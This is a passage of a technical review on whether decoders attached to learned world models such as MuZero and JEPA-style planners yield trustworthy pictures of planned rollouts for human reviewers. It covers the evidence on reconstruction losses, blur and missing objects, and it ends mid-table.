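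The latent space had so few dimensions that almost all of it could be plotted in three. The encoder had recovered much of the grid of positions and velocities, bent and stretched so that states with similar values lay together. This favours value-equivalent training, because the model had learned a good deal about the car's motion without any loss that targeted it. In MountainCar, though, position and velocity both affect when the car gets out, so theory would predict that the model has to keep them.

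They then plotted one successful drive twice, first by encoding every real observation, and then by encoding only the first observation and applying the dynamics network to the recorded actions from there on. The two paths separated, and the predicted path seemed to run through a completely different region. The same thing happened in repeated experiments.

MuZero's loss doesn't prevent this, because it compares only rewards, values and policies. Suppose the last two entries of the latent state contain everything that matters, and the encoder always sets the first two to 0 and 1 while the dynamics network sets them to 1 and 0. If the dynamics and prediction networks ignore the first two entries, the predictions and the loss are the same as if the encoder and dynamics network produced the same latent state. The software in the robot example would raise an alarm at every step, even if the predictions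 were perfect.

De Vries and colleagues tried two penalties to bring the paths together:

$$\ell^c=\sum_k\lVert s^{k+1}-\mathrm{sg}(h(o_{t+k+1}))\rVert^2\qquad\qquad \ell^d=\sum_k\lVert d(s^{k+1})-o_{t+k+1}\rVert^2$$

The left loss, though labelled contrastive, is the latent self-prediction loss that EfficientZero also uses in another form. The right loss is a reconstruction loss. It brings the paths together less directly, by training each imagined state to contain enough information for a decoder $d$ to reconstruct the real observation.

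Both penalties brought the paths closer together, especially the contrastive one. In MountainCar, where the only reward comes at the end, agents with either penalty learned faster, but all versions eventually reached the same score. In Cart Pole, which gives a reward at every step, neither penalty helped, and plain MuZero solved the task in about 75% of runs. A dense reward probably gives the latent state enough structure by itself, as de Vries and colleagues suggest. The contrastive idea has since worked well on harder tasks, and Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that EfficientZero gained more from its self-prediction loss than from either of its other two changes.

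Another of their tests counts in MuZero's favour. They let agents in MountainCar see a real observation only every so many steps, so the agents had to act on imagined states in between. All versions still solved the task when they saw one observation in ten, although training had unrolled the model for only three steps. One agent with the contrastive penalty managed with no new observation for up to 200 steps. These results come from a single run on an easy task, but they show that an imagined state can be far from the encoded one and still lead to the right action.

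### How much of a decision passes through the rollout

Even if MuZero's predictions were accurate and each predicted state came with a perfect picture, the pictures would explain the robot's choice only to the extent that the choice depended on the rollouts. MuZero's search also uses the policy prior, which the network computes directly from the latent state without simulating future steps.

A strong prior can keep MuZero's search from ever trying an action. Suppose the prior gives "forward" a probability of 0.95 and "aside" 0.05, and the simulations through "forward" have an average return of 0.5 after rescaling. The search gives an untried action a value of 0, so the score of "aside" is just its exploration bonus. Before the last of 50 simulations, that bonus is $1.25\times\sqrt{49}\times0.05\approx0.44$, still less than 0.5, so the search never tries "aside". All 50 rollouts in the log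 go forward, which leaves the reviewer no rollout of "aside" to compare them with. During training, MuZero adds some noise to the prior at the root, which can change this result.

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much search contributes to MuZero's performance. They trained versions of MuZero that used search for only some purposes on eight tasks: three Atari-style games, Sokoban, 9x9 Go and three that involve controlling a simulated body. One version computed its policy targets by looking only one step ahead instead of searching, and another chose its actions from the policy prior instead of by search. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

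| Version | Search for policy targets | Search for actions in training | Search for actions in the final test | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step | no | no | no | 46.7% |
| Learn | yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| Data | no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| Learn + data | yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it provides better targets and leads the agent to more useful experience. An agent trained with search keeps about 90% of its median score when it acts from its policy prior without searching. In a separate comparison on seven tasks, turning off search in fully trained agents lowered performance by 7.4 percentage points.

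A better model would not raise the agents' scores much. When Hamrick and colleagues let the trained agents search with the real simulator, using 25 to 625 simulations, the median score was only about 2 points higher than with the usual search. Agents trained with search trees only two steps deep also learned reasonably strong priors, even in Sokoban and Go.

Without search in the final test, the agents kept at least 87% of their score in six of the tasks, but two fell well below the median: Go, at 55.5%, and Acrobot, at 32.6%, where the agent has to swing up a double pendulum and rarely gets a reward. He et al. also found that, throughout training, search did substantially better than sampling from the prior in all three of their tasks. In Lunar Lander, part of that gap may exist because, when choosing actions, they sharpened the search's probabilities with a temperature of 0.35 but left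 the prior's unchanged.

Search matters little when MuZero acts, and the missing decoder is not the reason. Hamrick and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on five tasks with a reconstruction loss added. The model became slightly more accurate and the agents usually began to learn sooner, but the final scores and the contribution of search stayed about the same. A MuZero agent with readable rollouts would therefore still base much of its decision on the prior. The prior reflects earlier searches, but those took place during training and in other situations, so the log of the present decision doesn't contain them.

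A reviewer who only wants to know what will happen doesn't need the rollout to explain why the robot chose its route. If the rollout accurately shows the vase breaking, that is a good reason to veto the route, whether the choice came from search or from the policy prior. The explanation matters for other questions, such as whether the robot would take the same route if the vase stood elsewhere, or whether correcting the model's prediction would change the robot's behaviour. If the choice came from the prior, correcting the rollout may not change the action.

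More recent results with TD-MPC2 show a larger role for planning. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) compared the full planner with the policy prior alone on 103 continuous control tasks from four collections. It repeated the test on 102 of the tasks with disturbances, including noisy observations, sudden pushes and altered gravity. The first row gives average returns, and the other rows give success rates.

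| Tasks | Planner | Prior alone | Planner, disturbed | Prior alone, disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 820 | 560 | 616 | 390 |
| Meta-World | 84% | 82% | 51% | 49% |
| MyoSuite (simulated muscles) | 40% | 18% | 40% | 17% |
| ManiSkill2 (robot manipulation) | 65% | 48% | 66% | 63% |

On the Control Suite and MyoSuite, much of TD-MPC2's performance depends on planning at decision time. On Meta-World almost none of it does, and the ManiSkill2 figures are too uncertain to support a conclusion. The difference from MuZero may arise partly because MuZero trains its prior to imitate the search, while TD-MPC2 trains its prior to choose actions with high values under the value network. When Goh and colleagues trained a small separate network to imitate TD-MPC2's planner, that network did better than the prior on three of the four collections, though still much worse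 than the planner on the Control Suite.

They then built an agent that uses this imitator in familiar states and plans only when the latent state is unusual. The planner takes about 26 milliseconds per decision and the imitator about 0.4. At one setting, the agent planned on 18% of steps in the Control Suite and averaged a return of 785, compared with 820 when it planned on every step. That tradeoff makes sense for a robot that has to react quickly, but the other 82% of steps have no rollout to review, with or without a decoder. Under disturbances, the agent planned on 45% of steps. A reviewer would therefore at least get more rollouts when something unusual happens, which is when the model is most likely to be wrong.

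An agent may even look ahead without producing a rollout that anyone could log. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a Sokoban agent that has no separate world model. The evidence suggests that the agent learned to search within its own network, and that it searches more thoroughly if it has to wait a few steps before its first move. Similarly, He et al. suspect that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the network a more powerful way to compute values and policies, and less by finding better plans.

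### What small deterministic tasks leave untested

He and colleagues used latent states of 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander, and de Vries and colleagues used 4 or 8. MuZero's latent state for Atari has 9,216 numbers, and MuZero trained on far more data. A larger model might predict unfamiliar actions better, so these results don't show how large the errors would be in a large system. The finding that accuracy depends on the training data seems more likely to hold there, since Guei and colleagues saw a similar effect in board games. But nobody has measured it in a system that controls a robot in a busy room.

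The experiments also don't show that reconstruction would have prevented the errors, because He et al. did not run their test on a model with a decoder. They expect that losses with more detailed targets, including reconstruction and self-prediction, might generalise better when data are scarce, but they leave the comparison to future work.

Chance is the largest gap. Hamrick and colleagues note that their tasks were mostly deterministic and fully observable, and that each agent learned a single task. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that MuZero's kind of loss has a problem that can't appear in a model with only one outcome per action. Suppose the robot's box falls off half the time, and the next state is worth 1 if it stays on and 0 if it falls. A model that samples its predictions could get these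 odds exactly right. But its sample and the real outcome are independent, so they disagree half the time, and the average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an error of only 0.25. In general, the average error is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat V]-\mathbb{E}[V]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat V)+\mathrm{Var}(V)$$

where $\hat V$ is the value of the predicted state and $V$ that of the real one. The middle term penalises a model for showing any spread at all. Voelcker and colleagues prove that even with a perfect stochastic model, the loss can lead the value network to the wrong values. They correct the model's part of the problem by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it, and they recommend training the value network with a separate loss.

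MuZero's deterministic model avoids this bias, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can predict correct one-step values even in a random environment. The reviewer then gets 0.5 for the box, which is the correct average but matches neither outcome.

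## What decoders attached to MuZero show

MuZero doesn't need a decoder, but researchers can attach one to see what its latent states contain. The decoder's images are evidence about ordinary MuZero if the decoder is detached, meaning that its reconstruction loss doesn't train MuZero. When the two are trained jointly and the decoder reconstructs an object correctly, the latent state may encode that object only because of the reconstruction loss.

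Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, used a detached decoder to find out what information ordinary MuZero keeps, and compared it with a version trained with a joint decoder. Guei and colleagues (2024, revised July 2025) used only joint decoders in their study of five games. Their pictures show how readable MuZero's rollouts can become when it is trained to make them so, and their scores show how much playing strength is lost as a result.

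### Ordinary MuZero in Chaser and Climber

Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games in which a program generates the levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels for 30 million frames and then played levels it had never seen.

Anand and colleagues made pictures for two of the games by decoding the latent states of an ordinary MuZero agent. A stop-gradient kept the decoder from influencing those states. In Chaser, the player's character collects objects in a maze while enemies pursue it. In Climber, it climbs from platform to platform. For both games, the researchers decoded the encoder's state for the current image and the imagined state five steps later, the furthest MuZero unrolled its model in training.

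In Chaser, the decoder placed the character precisely at the current step but not five steps ahead. In the agent with a joint decoder, the decoded images still showed the character's position after several imagined steps and captured other fine details better, such as the positions of enemies.

Value equivalence doesn't explain this loss, because the character's position in Chaser determines what it can collect and whether an enemy catches it. Anand and colleagues found the result somewhat surprising for this reason, and suggest that in complex, varied environments, reward may be too weak a signal to teach a model even the dynamics that matter for the task. In that case, someone reviewing the robot's plan might find that the box, as well as the vase, has disappeared from the picture after five steps.

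The evidence consists of example frames from two games, and the comparison has a possible flaw. The joint decoder's loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i,j,f}(X_{ijf}-Y_{ijf})^2+\max_{i,j,f}\,(X_{ijf}-Y_{ijf})^2$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two images, $i$ and $j$ give the pixel, $f$ is the colour channel and $|X|$ is the number of entries. The second term is there to stop the decoder from neglecting small objects. An image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 entries. If a character of 25 pixels is missing and every one of its 75 entries is wrong by 1, the average error is only 0.0027, but the maximum is 1. Anand and colleagues describe the detached decoder as trained on mean squared error, which suggests that it lacked this second term. Part of the difference between the pictures could therefore come from the decoders. It would not explain why the detached decoder could find the character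 at the current step but not later.

A detached decoder can also fail because imagined states are formatted differently from encoded ones, as de Vries and colleagues saw in MuZero. When EfficientZero was trained without its self-prediction loss, its imagined states decoded into unrecognisable images. Ye and colleagues attribute this to such a shift, because a decoder fitted to the same frozen network reconstructed the current state well. A decoder trained only on encoded states may fail even if the imagined state still contains the character's position. Training it on imagined states as well, each paired with the real image from that moment, would remove much of the ambiguity about whether information is missing or only formatted differently.

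### Better pictures and better scores

Anand and colleagues also compared the reconstruction loss with two losses that produce no images, a contrastive loss and SPR's self-predictive loss. The table gives scores on unseen levels, scaled so that 0 and 1 are the listed minimum and maximum for each game.

| Test | Plain MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With self-prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
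| 16 games, 500 training levels | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Chaser only | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Climber only | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 16 games, unlimited training levels | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With 500 levels, reconstruction helped less than the other losses, and almost all of its gain came from the games Jumper, Climber, Fruitbot and Miner. With unlimited levels, reconstruction helped the most, although that result comes from only one or two runs per version. So a designer who wants the highest score has no general reason to avoid reconstruction, and in some of these games it helps a lot.

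Chaser is the odd case, because the joint decoder kept the character in the picture without changing the median score. The losses that don't reconstruct pictures nearly quadrupled the score. Plain MuZero also played Chaser badly, so the character was missing from a model that had failed at its task. This doesn't show whether a value-equivalent model that plays Chaser well would lose the character too.

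Anand and colleagues then tested whether agents could transfer to new tasks on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agents trained on either 10 or 45 tasks and then faced tasks with new reward functions, first without practice and later with 10 million frames of practice.

| Success rate | Plain MuZero | With reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 training tasks | 97.6% | 97.8% |
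| New tasks, no practice | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after practice | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 training tasks | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, no practice | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| New tasks, after practice | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction did not clearly improve performance. Success rates after practice look slightly better with it, but each comes from two or three runs, and the agents with reconstruction did no better over the practice period as a whole. The other losses often hurt performance. After practice on the new tasks in the smaller set, the contrastive agent succeeded in 60.0% of episodes and the self-predictive agent in 51.3%.

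One explanation Anand and colleagues offer for the weak transfer is that the model over-represents whatever mattered in the training tasks. But a reviewer only needs the picture to show the vase, and doesn't need the agent to adapt to a new reward.

### Five games with a joint decoder

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero on 9x9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda_d\sum_{k=0}^{5}\ell^d\big(o_{t+k},\,d(s^k)\big)+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

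where $d$ is the decoder, $\ell^d$ measures the difference between the real observation and the decoded one, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$ is EfficientZero's self-prediction loss. The sum runs over imagined states as well as the encoded one. The weights $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_c$ set how strongly each addition shapes the network.

In the board games, $\lambda_d=1$ and $\lambda_c=0$ were enough for clear pictures. The Atari decoders used $\lambda_d=25$ and $\lambda_c=1$. An Atari frame is much harder to reconstruct than a board, which in Gomoku is 900 zeros and ones.

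They then compared each agent with one trained the same way but with $\lambda_d=0$. Board-game strength is measured in Elo points, a rating based on game results, and the agent without a decoder is fixed at 1,000. The Atari figures are average scores over 100 games.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9x9 Go | 1,088.74 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,048.96 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 358.90 | 383.17 |
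| Ms. Pacman | 4,528.70 | 3,732.80 |
| Pong | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The Elo ratings come from 200 games against the agent without a decoder. A lead of 88.74 corresponds to 125 points out of 200, and a lead of 48.96 to 114. So the decoder seems to have helped a little in the board games. With the decoder, the score was 21% higher in Ms. Pacman and 6% lower in Breakout. Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder doesn't significantly affect overall strength, which agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' earlier finding that a reconstruction loss didn't change MuZero's behaviour qualitatively.

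Their later tests suggest that the individual differences are weak evidence. They trained Go agents with four decoder weights between 0.1 and 2, each with and without the consistency loss. The eight ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131, with no clear trend. Four were above the rating of the agent without a decoder and four were below it, so the lead of 89 points may just reflect variation between training runs.

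In Go, all of these settings produced clear boards. The only noticeable errors appeared with decoder weights below 1, when some agents' decoded boards had misplaced stones in a ko. In a ko, two players could capture single stones back and forth forever if the rules allowed it. The consistency loss made almost no difference to the pictures.

It made a large difference in Breakout, where the decoder weight mattered too:

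| Decoder weight in Breakout | Score without consistency loss | Score with consistency loss | Decoded images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 350.90 | 384.12 | mostly wrong |
| 15 | 351.47 | 382.47 | mostly wrong |
| 25 | 330.61 | 358.90 | much better |
| 35 | 367.12 | 359.39 | much better |

With the consistency loss, the agents that gave good pictures scored about 24 points less than those that gave bad ones. This pattern does not appear without the consistency loss, and Guei and colleagues see no clear trend here either, so it is unclear whether readability lowers scores. Large weights also made training less stable. Occasional spikes in the decoder's loss damaged both the play and the pictures until Guei and colleagues limited the size of the decoder's gradients.

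An agent with a decoder weight of 1 played Breakout as well as the agent without a decoder, but its decoder produced mostly wrong pictures. A reviewer who saw only those pictures could easily conclude that the agent was not tracking the state of the game.

### How the pictures decay

Guei and colleagues decoded states at unroll depths of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurry by depth 20. In the Atari games, errors appeared sooner and affected mostly small or moving things: the paddle and bricks in Breakout, the ghosts and Pacman in Ms. Pacman, the ball in Pong, and the score display in all three.

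The pictures were also worse for positions from the beginning of training, which the finished agent no longer reached. Blurry stones appeared where none belonged, and bricks, ghosts and the ball in Pong could be missing.

To follow whole games, Guei and colleagues plotted each picture as a point in two dimensions. In the board games, the path of the predicted states stayed close to that of the real boards, even when the model predicted every later state from only the opening position and the recorded moves. In the Atari games, the paths matched only when each rollout restarted from a real observation five steps earlier, which is also how far the models unrolled in training. Errors in Breakout and Ms. Pacman stopped growing after about 100 steps, but the pictures were already poor by then.

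The robot with the box needs far more than five steps on either route, so a picture of the delivery could be unreliable unless longer training rollouts help.

Guei and colleagues note that their Atari pictures are much better than those Ye and colleagues got from EfficientZero, and suggest that the large decoder weight is the reason. The large weight helped because they trained the decoder jointly with the model, so the decoder's loss could change the latent states. Ye and colleagues froze their network before fitting a decoder, so no decoder weight could have had that effect. EfficientZero had also learned from only two hours of play. The better pictures therefore don't show that the earlier decoder missed information in EfficientZero's latent states.

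### The missing ball in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The decoded images showed the paddle and the bricks but not the ball, even when the decoder worked from the encoder's state with no imagined steps.

Yet this agent scored 358.90 on average, about twelve times the human score of 30.5 that Ye and colleagues list for the game. It could hardly have done so without information about the ball's position. MuZero computes its policy prior, values and every imagined state from the encoder's latent state, so that latent state must have contained this information.

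The ball is most likely missing because it covers only a few pixels, and leaving them out barely raises the decoder's loss. Anand and colleagues added a maximum term to their loss, which addresses this problem, but Guei and colleagues don't describe using one.

So a reviewer can't take an object's absence from the picture as proof that the latent state lacks it, even with a joint decoder at a weight of 25. With the ball, we can tell that something is wrong because the agent's score depends on it. We have no such check for a vase that doesn't affect the reward. If the vase is missing from a decoded picture of the room, the encoder may have dropped it or the decoder may have failed to draw it, and the robot will perform the same either way.

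### A search tree with pictures

Guei and colleagues took one of MuZero's search trees for Gomoku and decoded the latent state at each node. This produced a log with a predicted board next to every action, which is what a reviewer would want. *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning* (2024), the first version of their paper, gives the values for ten nodes from Black's point of view. Values close to 1 mean that Black is almost sure to win.

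| Node | Position | Policy prior | Value for Black | Decoded board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | the real current position | none | 0.8491 | accurate |
| A | possible | 0.1141 | 0.9621 | accurate |
| B | possible | 0.6989 | 0.9921 | accurate |
| D | possible | 0.9722 | 0.9531 | accurate |
| E | possible | 0.8179 | 0.9708 | accurate |
| C | a stone on an occupied point | 0.0005 | 0.9130 | blurred |
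| F | White makes five in a row after Black has won | 0.0068 | 0.9952 | blurred |
| G | a further move after the end | 0.0100 | 0.9921 | blurred |
| H | a further move after the end | 0.0069 | 0.9945 | blurred |
| I | a further move after the end | 0.0048 | 0.9950 | blurred |

Near the end of a game, few sensible moves remain to explore, so a larger share of the search tree lies beyond the end of the game. This share also grows with the number of simulations.

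The decoder reconstructed the five possible positions accurately but blurred the five impossible ones. A reviewer can therefore see which lines of the search the model handles as real play and can ignore the rest.

In this example, though, the reviewer doesn't need a decoder to find the implausible lines, because the policy prior would have sorted these ten nodes just as well. Every impossible move has a prior of 0.01 or less, and every possible move in the table has at least 0.11. The decoded picture may add something in other trees, where many legal but bad moves would also have a low prior.

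At node F, White has just completed five in a row, which would normally win the game, but Black had already won. The value for Black stays at 0.9952. The latent state evidently still encodes the result of the game, even though the decoder can no longer reconstruct the board from it.

To check whether this was a coincidence, Guei and colleagues took 500 games from late in training and unrolled the model 100 steps past the end of each one. The predicted values stayed close to the true result for about ten steps past the end, then became inaccurate.

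MuZero's usual training helps to explain this. Schrittwieser and colleagues treated the end of a game as a state that lasts forever, so that the network would learn to keep predicting the same value if the search went past it. But no real observation shows two stones on the same point, so nothing in training determines what picture the decoder should produce in that case.

### What a reviewer can infer from blur

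Blur often means that the latent state leaves something open. Suppose a latent state is compatible with an intact vase in 70% of cases and a broken one in 30%, and a particular pixel is white (1) if the vase is intact and black (0) if it isn't. A decoder with a squared-error loss chooses the brightness $x$ that minimises

$$0.7\,(1-x)^2+0.3\,x^2$$

The minimum is at $x=0.7$, a light grey. The reviewer sees a ghostly vase that matches neither outcome.

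*Sensorimotor World Models* demonstrates this averaging with a small triangle that moves around an image. The model learned mainly about things the actions could change. When the actions controlled the triangle's position but not its direction, a decoder fitted to the frozen latent states drew a round smudge in the right place. When the actions controlled both, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. When the actions controlled neither, it drew the same average pattern for every image. In this case, a person could tell from the smudge that the latent state had kept the triangle's position but lost its direction.

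Guei and colleagues interpret the blur in the Gomoku tree differently, as a sign that MuZero is unfamiliar with those positions. The same would apply to possible situations that the agent rarely meets, such as those from early in training. For the robot that nearly always goes straight, the detour is unfamiliar, so pictures of the detour could be blurred even if nothing about it is uncertain or dangerous. The reviewer needs those pictures to compare the routes.

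The decoder may also be too weak. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) checks this for LeWorldModel and a sensorimotor model by doubling the decoders from 12 to 24 layers with the encoders frozen. Parts of a robot and nearby objects still came out distorted or blurred. This makes it less likely that the decoders were too small, although the Breakout ball shows that a decoder of any size can miss small objects if its loss gives them little weight.

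A reviewer who sees a blur where the vase should be therefore can't tell from this picture what happens to the vase. That is still a good reason to hold back the plan, or to have the robot stop halfway and take a new photograph.

### Why good play can rest on states that depict nothing

MuZero chooses moves by comparing predicted values, and these can be accurate even when the image decoded from its latent state is meaningless. For example, after a Gomoku game ends, the dynamics network only has to preserve the information about who won. It can scramble the rest of the latent state without changing any predicted value, so the search still prefers the winning move.

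*VPFlow* (2026) gives an example outside board games. It compares two agents in a simulated task where each has to reach a goal from images. One agent's world model learned to predict values, and the other's learned to predict latent states. *VPFlow* replayed the actions from each agent's successful episodes in that agent's world model for 16 steps. The value-trained model had larger errors in its latent states throughout, and its imagined states left the region that real trajectories occupy. But its value errors were smaller, and the agent using it reached the goal. *VPFlow* concludes that latent error is an unreliable guide to whether planning will succeed.

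That advice is sound for someone who wants the agent to reach its goal, but it doesn't help a reviewer, because a designer who follows it will select models by their value errors and has no reason to prefer one whose imagined states can be decoded. A decoder fitted to encodings of real states would be given imagined states unlike any it was fitted to.

### The price of a joint decoder

The obvious remedy is to train a decoder jointly with the model, and this seems to do little harm to MuZero's performance. The evidence includes the results from Procgen, Meta-World and Guei and colleagues' five games, as well as a test in *UniZero* (2024), which describes a later MuZero-type agent with a transformer as its world model. Adding a reconstruction loss to that agent had a negligible effect on its score in Pong and in a task that required it to remember a colour. *UniZero* treats the lack of improvement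 as a reason to leave the decoder out, but anyone who wants to review the agent's plans has reason to include it, because the score doesn't fall.

None of these experiments used an unrelated video as the task's background, the condition in which reconstruction reduced the performance of Dreamer-type agents the most. The small loss seen in these experiments may therefore be larger for a robot in a crowded warehouse.

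Training a decoder jointly with the model also changes the model under review. If a company trains one robot without a decoder and another with a joint decoder, pictures from the second are weak evidence about the first, even if both deliver boxes equally well. Anand and colleagues' Chaser agents had a median score of 0.24 both with and without reconstruction, but only the version with the joint decoder kept track of the character over several imagined steps. Tang and colleagues found that removing the image loss from their robot's world model changed how much its policy improved.

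This matters less if the company deploys the robot that has the joint decoder. The pictures then come from the model the robot plans with, and the reviewer can compare them with what happens. The robot's values may still not account for the vase, but the reviewer can veto a plan that breaks it.

A robot already in use without a decoder can only be given a detached one, which may fail to show information that the robot's model contains. To measure how often this happens, researchers could train MuZero with each kind of decoder, using the same decoder loss, and count over thousands of frames how often a given object is missing from each decoder's images at each depth. Guei and colleagues have released their five models with decoders, which would provide the jointly trained half of the comparison.

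## Pictures recovered from self-predictive models, and whether they can be believed

Latent self-prediction gives every entry of the latent state a training target, so the state should give a decoder more information than it would in ordinary MuZero. Researchers who build such models often fit a decoder after training to see what the model predicts. The planner never uses the decoded pictures. They can look convincing even where they are wrong, so a reviewer needs ways to check them.

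### LeWorldModel's decoder

LeWorldModel, a JEPA model that uses the SIGReg penalty to avoid collapse, compresses a 224 by 224 pixel colour image to 192 numbers, 784 times fewer than the image contains. Maes and colleagues trained a small transformer to reconstruct images from these latent states. It has 196 learned query vectors, one for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Each query draws on the latent state through several layers, and a last layer turns the result into the pixels of its patch.

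The world model received three real frames and a list of actions, and a decoder turned the latent states it predicted into pictures. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, the pictures tracked the agent and the block closely. In OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the pictures kept the layout of the scene and the movement of the cube but lost the angle of the gripper when the model predicted further ahead.

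Maes and colleagues also trained probes, small models that each estimate one physical quantity from the latent state of a real image. The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the true values, where 1 is perfect. DINO-WM, the comparison model, predicts the features of DINOv2, a frozen image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear probe | LeWorldModel, nonlinear probe | DINO-WM, nonlinear probe |
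| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T: block position | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Cube: cube position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Cube: gripper position | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Cube: gripper rotation | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.917 |
| Cube: cube rotation | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.304 |

Even a nonlinear probe can recover little from the latent state about how the gripper or the cube is turned, so the decoder isn't the main reason the gripper angle is lost. If a decoded picture shows the cube at a definite angle, that angle comes mostly from the decoder rather than the latent state.

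DINO-WM preserves the gripper's rotation far better, probably because of its pretraining, as Maes and colleagues suggest. Such pretraining could help a reviewer, since an encoder trained on a wide range of images is less likely to leave a vase out of its representation than one trained only on the robot's own recordings. But DINO-WM took about 48 times as long to plan.

On Push-T, LeWorldModel reached the goal in 96.0% of trials and DINO-WM in 92.0%. LeWorldModel did slightly worse than DINO-WM with the cube, and worse in Two-Room, a simple game in which a dot has to pass through a door.

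When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss during training, success on Push-T fell from 96.0% to 86.0%. They suggest that the loss makes the encoder store visual details that control doesn't need. This is direct evidence that a joint decoder can hurt a self-predictive planner, but it comes from a single task. Ordinary design choices also lowered success about as much. Success fell to 86.7% with a larger dynamics network, and to 85.3% when the dropout rate (the share of the network that training randomly switches off) was raised from 0.1 to 0.2. Tuning these settings for the version with a decoder might have closed some of the gap.

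### Decoders for pretrained encoders

*V-JEPA 2* describes a decoder for a much larger model. The researchers trained it on the frozen encoder's output for real video, with a squared-error loss on the pixels, and then applied it unchanged to predicted latent states. The decoder handles each frame separately, without random sampling. In the published example, the robot arm moves as it should and the shelf behind it stays still. The shelf is weak evidence because a model that only copied the first frame would also get it right.

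*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses similar decoders for V-JEPA 2 features and for DINOv2 features, which DINO-WM predicts. Its examples are successful plans, so a reviewer would need to see some failures to judge whether the pictures can expose a bad plan.

The decoder in *RoboJEPA* (2026) is a diffusion model designed to add material the world model did not predict. The world model can predict five latent states per second, which the decoder expands into video at 20 frames per second. The decoder therefore has to generate three frames between each pair of predicted states, and *RoboJEPA* notes that it "imagines unseen motion". This makes the video smoother, but if the robot's box reached the vase between two predicted states, the collision on screen would come from the decoder and not from the world model.

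### Are the abstract levels of a long plan harder to read?

Long plans are difficult for a model that predicts a fraction of a second at a time. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks up to four JEPA models, each with its own latent space. In its simulated tasks, one prediction at level 1 covers five control steps, and each higher level covers twice as many as the one below, so one prediction at level 4 covers 40. The top level plans all the way to the goal. Its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to level 1, which produces motor commands. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, using three levels raised success from 18% to 73%.

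They then froze the models and fitted a decoder and a set of probes to each level. They measured the probes' errors as

$$\text{NMSE}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

where $y$ is the true quantity and $\hat y$ the probe's estimate. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. They plot the errors by level without printing the figures, but the direction is clear. In AntMaze, the error for the robot's position stayed low at all four levels, while the error for its body (mainly joint angles and speeds) rose from level to level. The legs in the decoded pictures became less distinct. In a game with four rooms, the agent is a red dot, and a blue dot wanders about on its own and occasionally jumps to a random place. The red dot remained visible at the higher levels and the blue one faded.

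Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how far ahead each level has to predict. The blue dot is more likely to jump over a longer stretch, so an encoder that keeps its position has higher prediction error. The effect also depends on the data. They compared how quickly the fastest and slowest parts of each scene change. In three datasets where the ratio of these speeds was between 3.1 and 12.7, level 2 lost information about the fast part. In Push-T, OGBench-Cube and DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.6, and probes worked about as well on level 2 as on level 1.

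The abstract levels aren't always harder to read, but they can lose things that change quickly or unpredictably. In the room with the vase, a top-level picture would probably show the robot's route and the furniture, but it could omit a cat running across the floor. A standing vase might well appear because it changes slowly, though none of these experiments included anything that breaks.

Switching to level 1 doesn't give the reviewer all the details, because in the simulated tasks level 1 plans only as far as the next intermediate target. The later part of the plan exists only at the higher levels until the robot reaches it.

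### Pictures that show what the latent state lacks

A decoded picture can mislead a reviewer by showing something the latent state doesn't contain, leaving out something the state does contain, or showing something that has no influence on the plan.

When an encoder drops an object, the decoder still has to fill that part of the picture with something. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*. They added moving distractors to six simulated tasks. In five of these, the distractors were two grey boxes that were larger than the objects the robot had to handle and wobbled without affecting anything. They then fitted linear probes to four models, and the table gives the average share of variance that the probes explained.

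| Model | Trained with reconstruction | Robot and task objects | Distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeWAM (their model) | no | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LeWorldModel | no | 0.62 | 0.00 |
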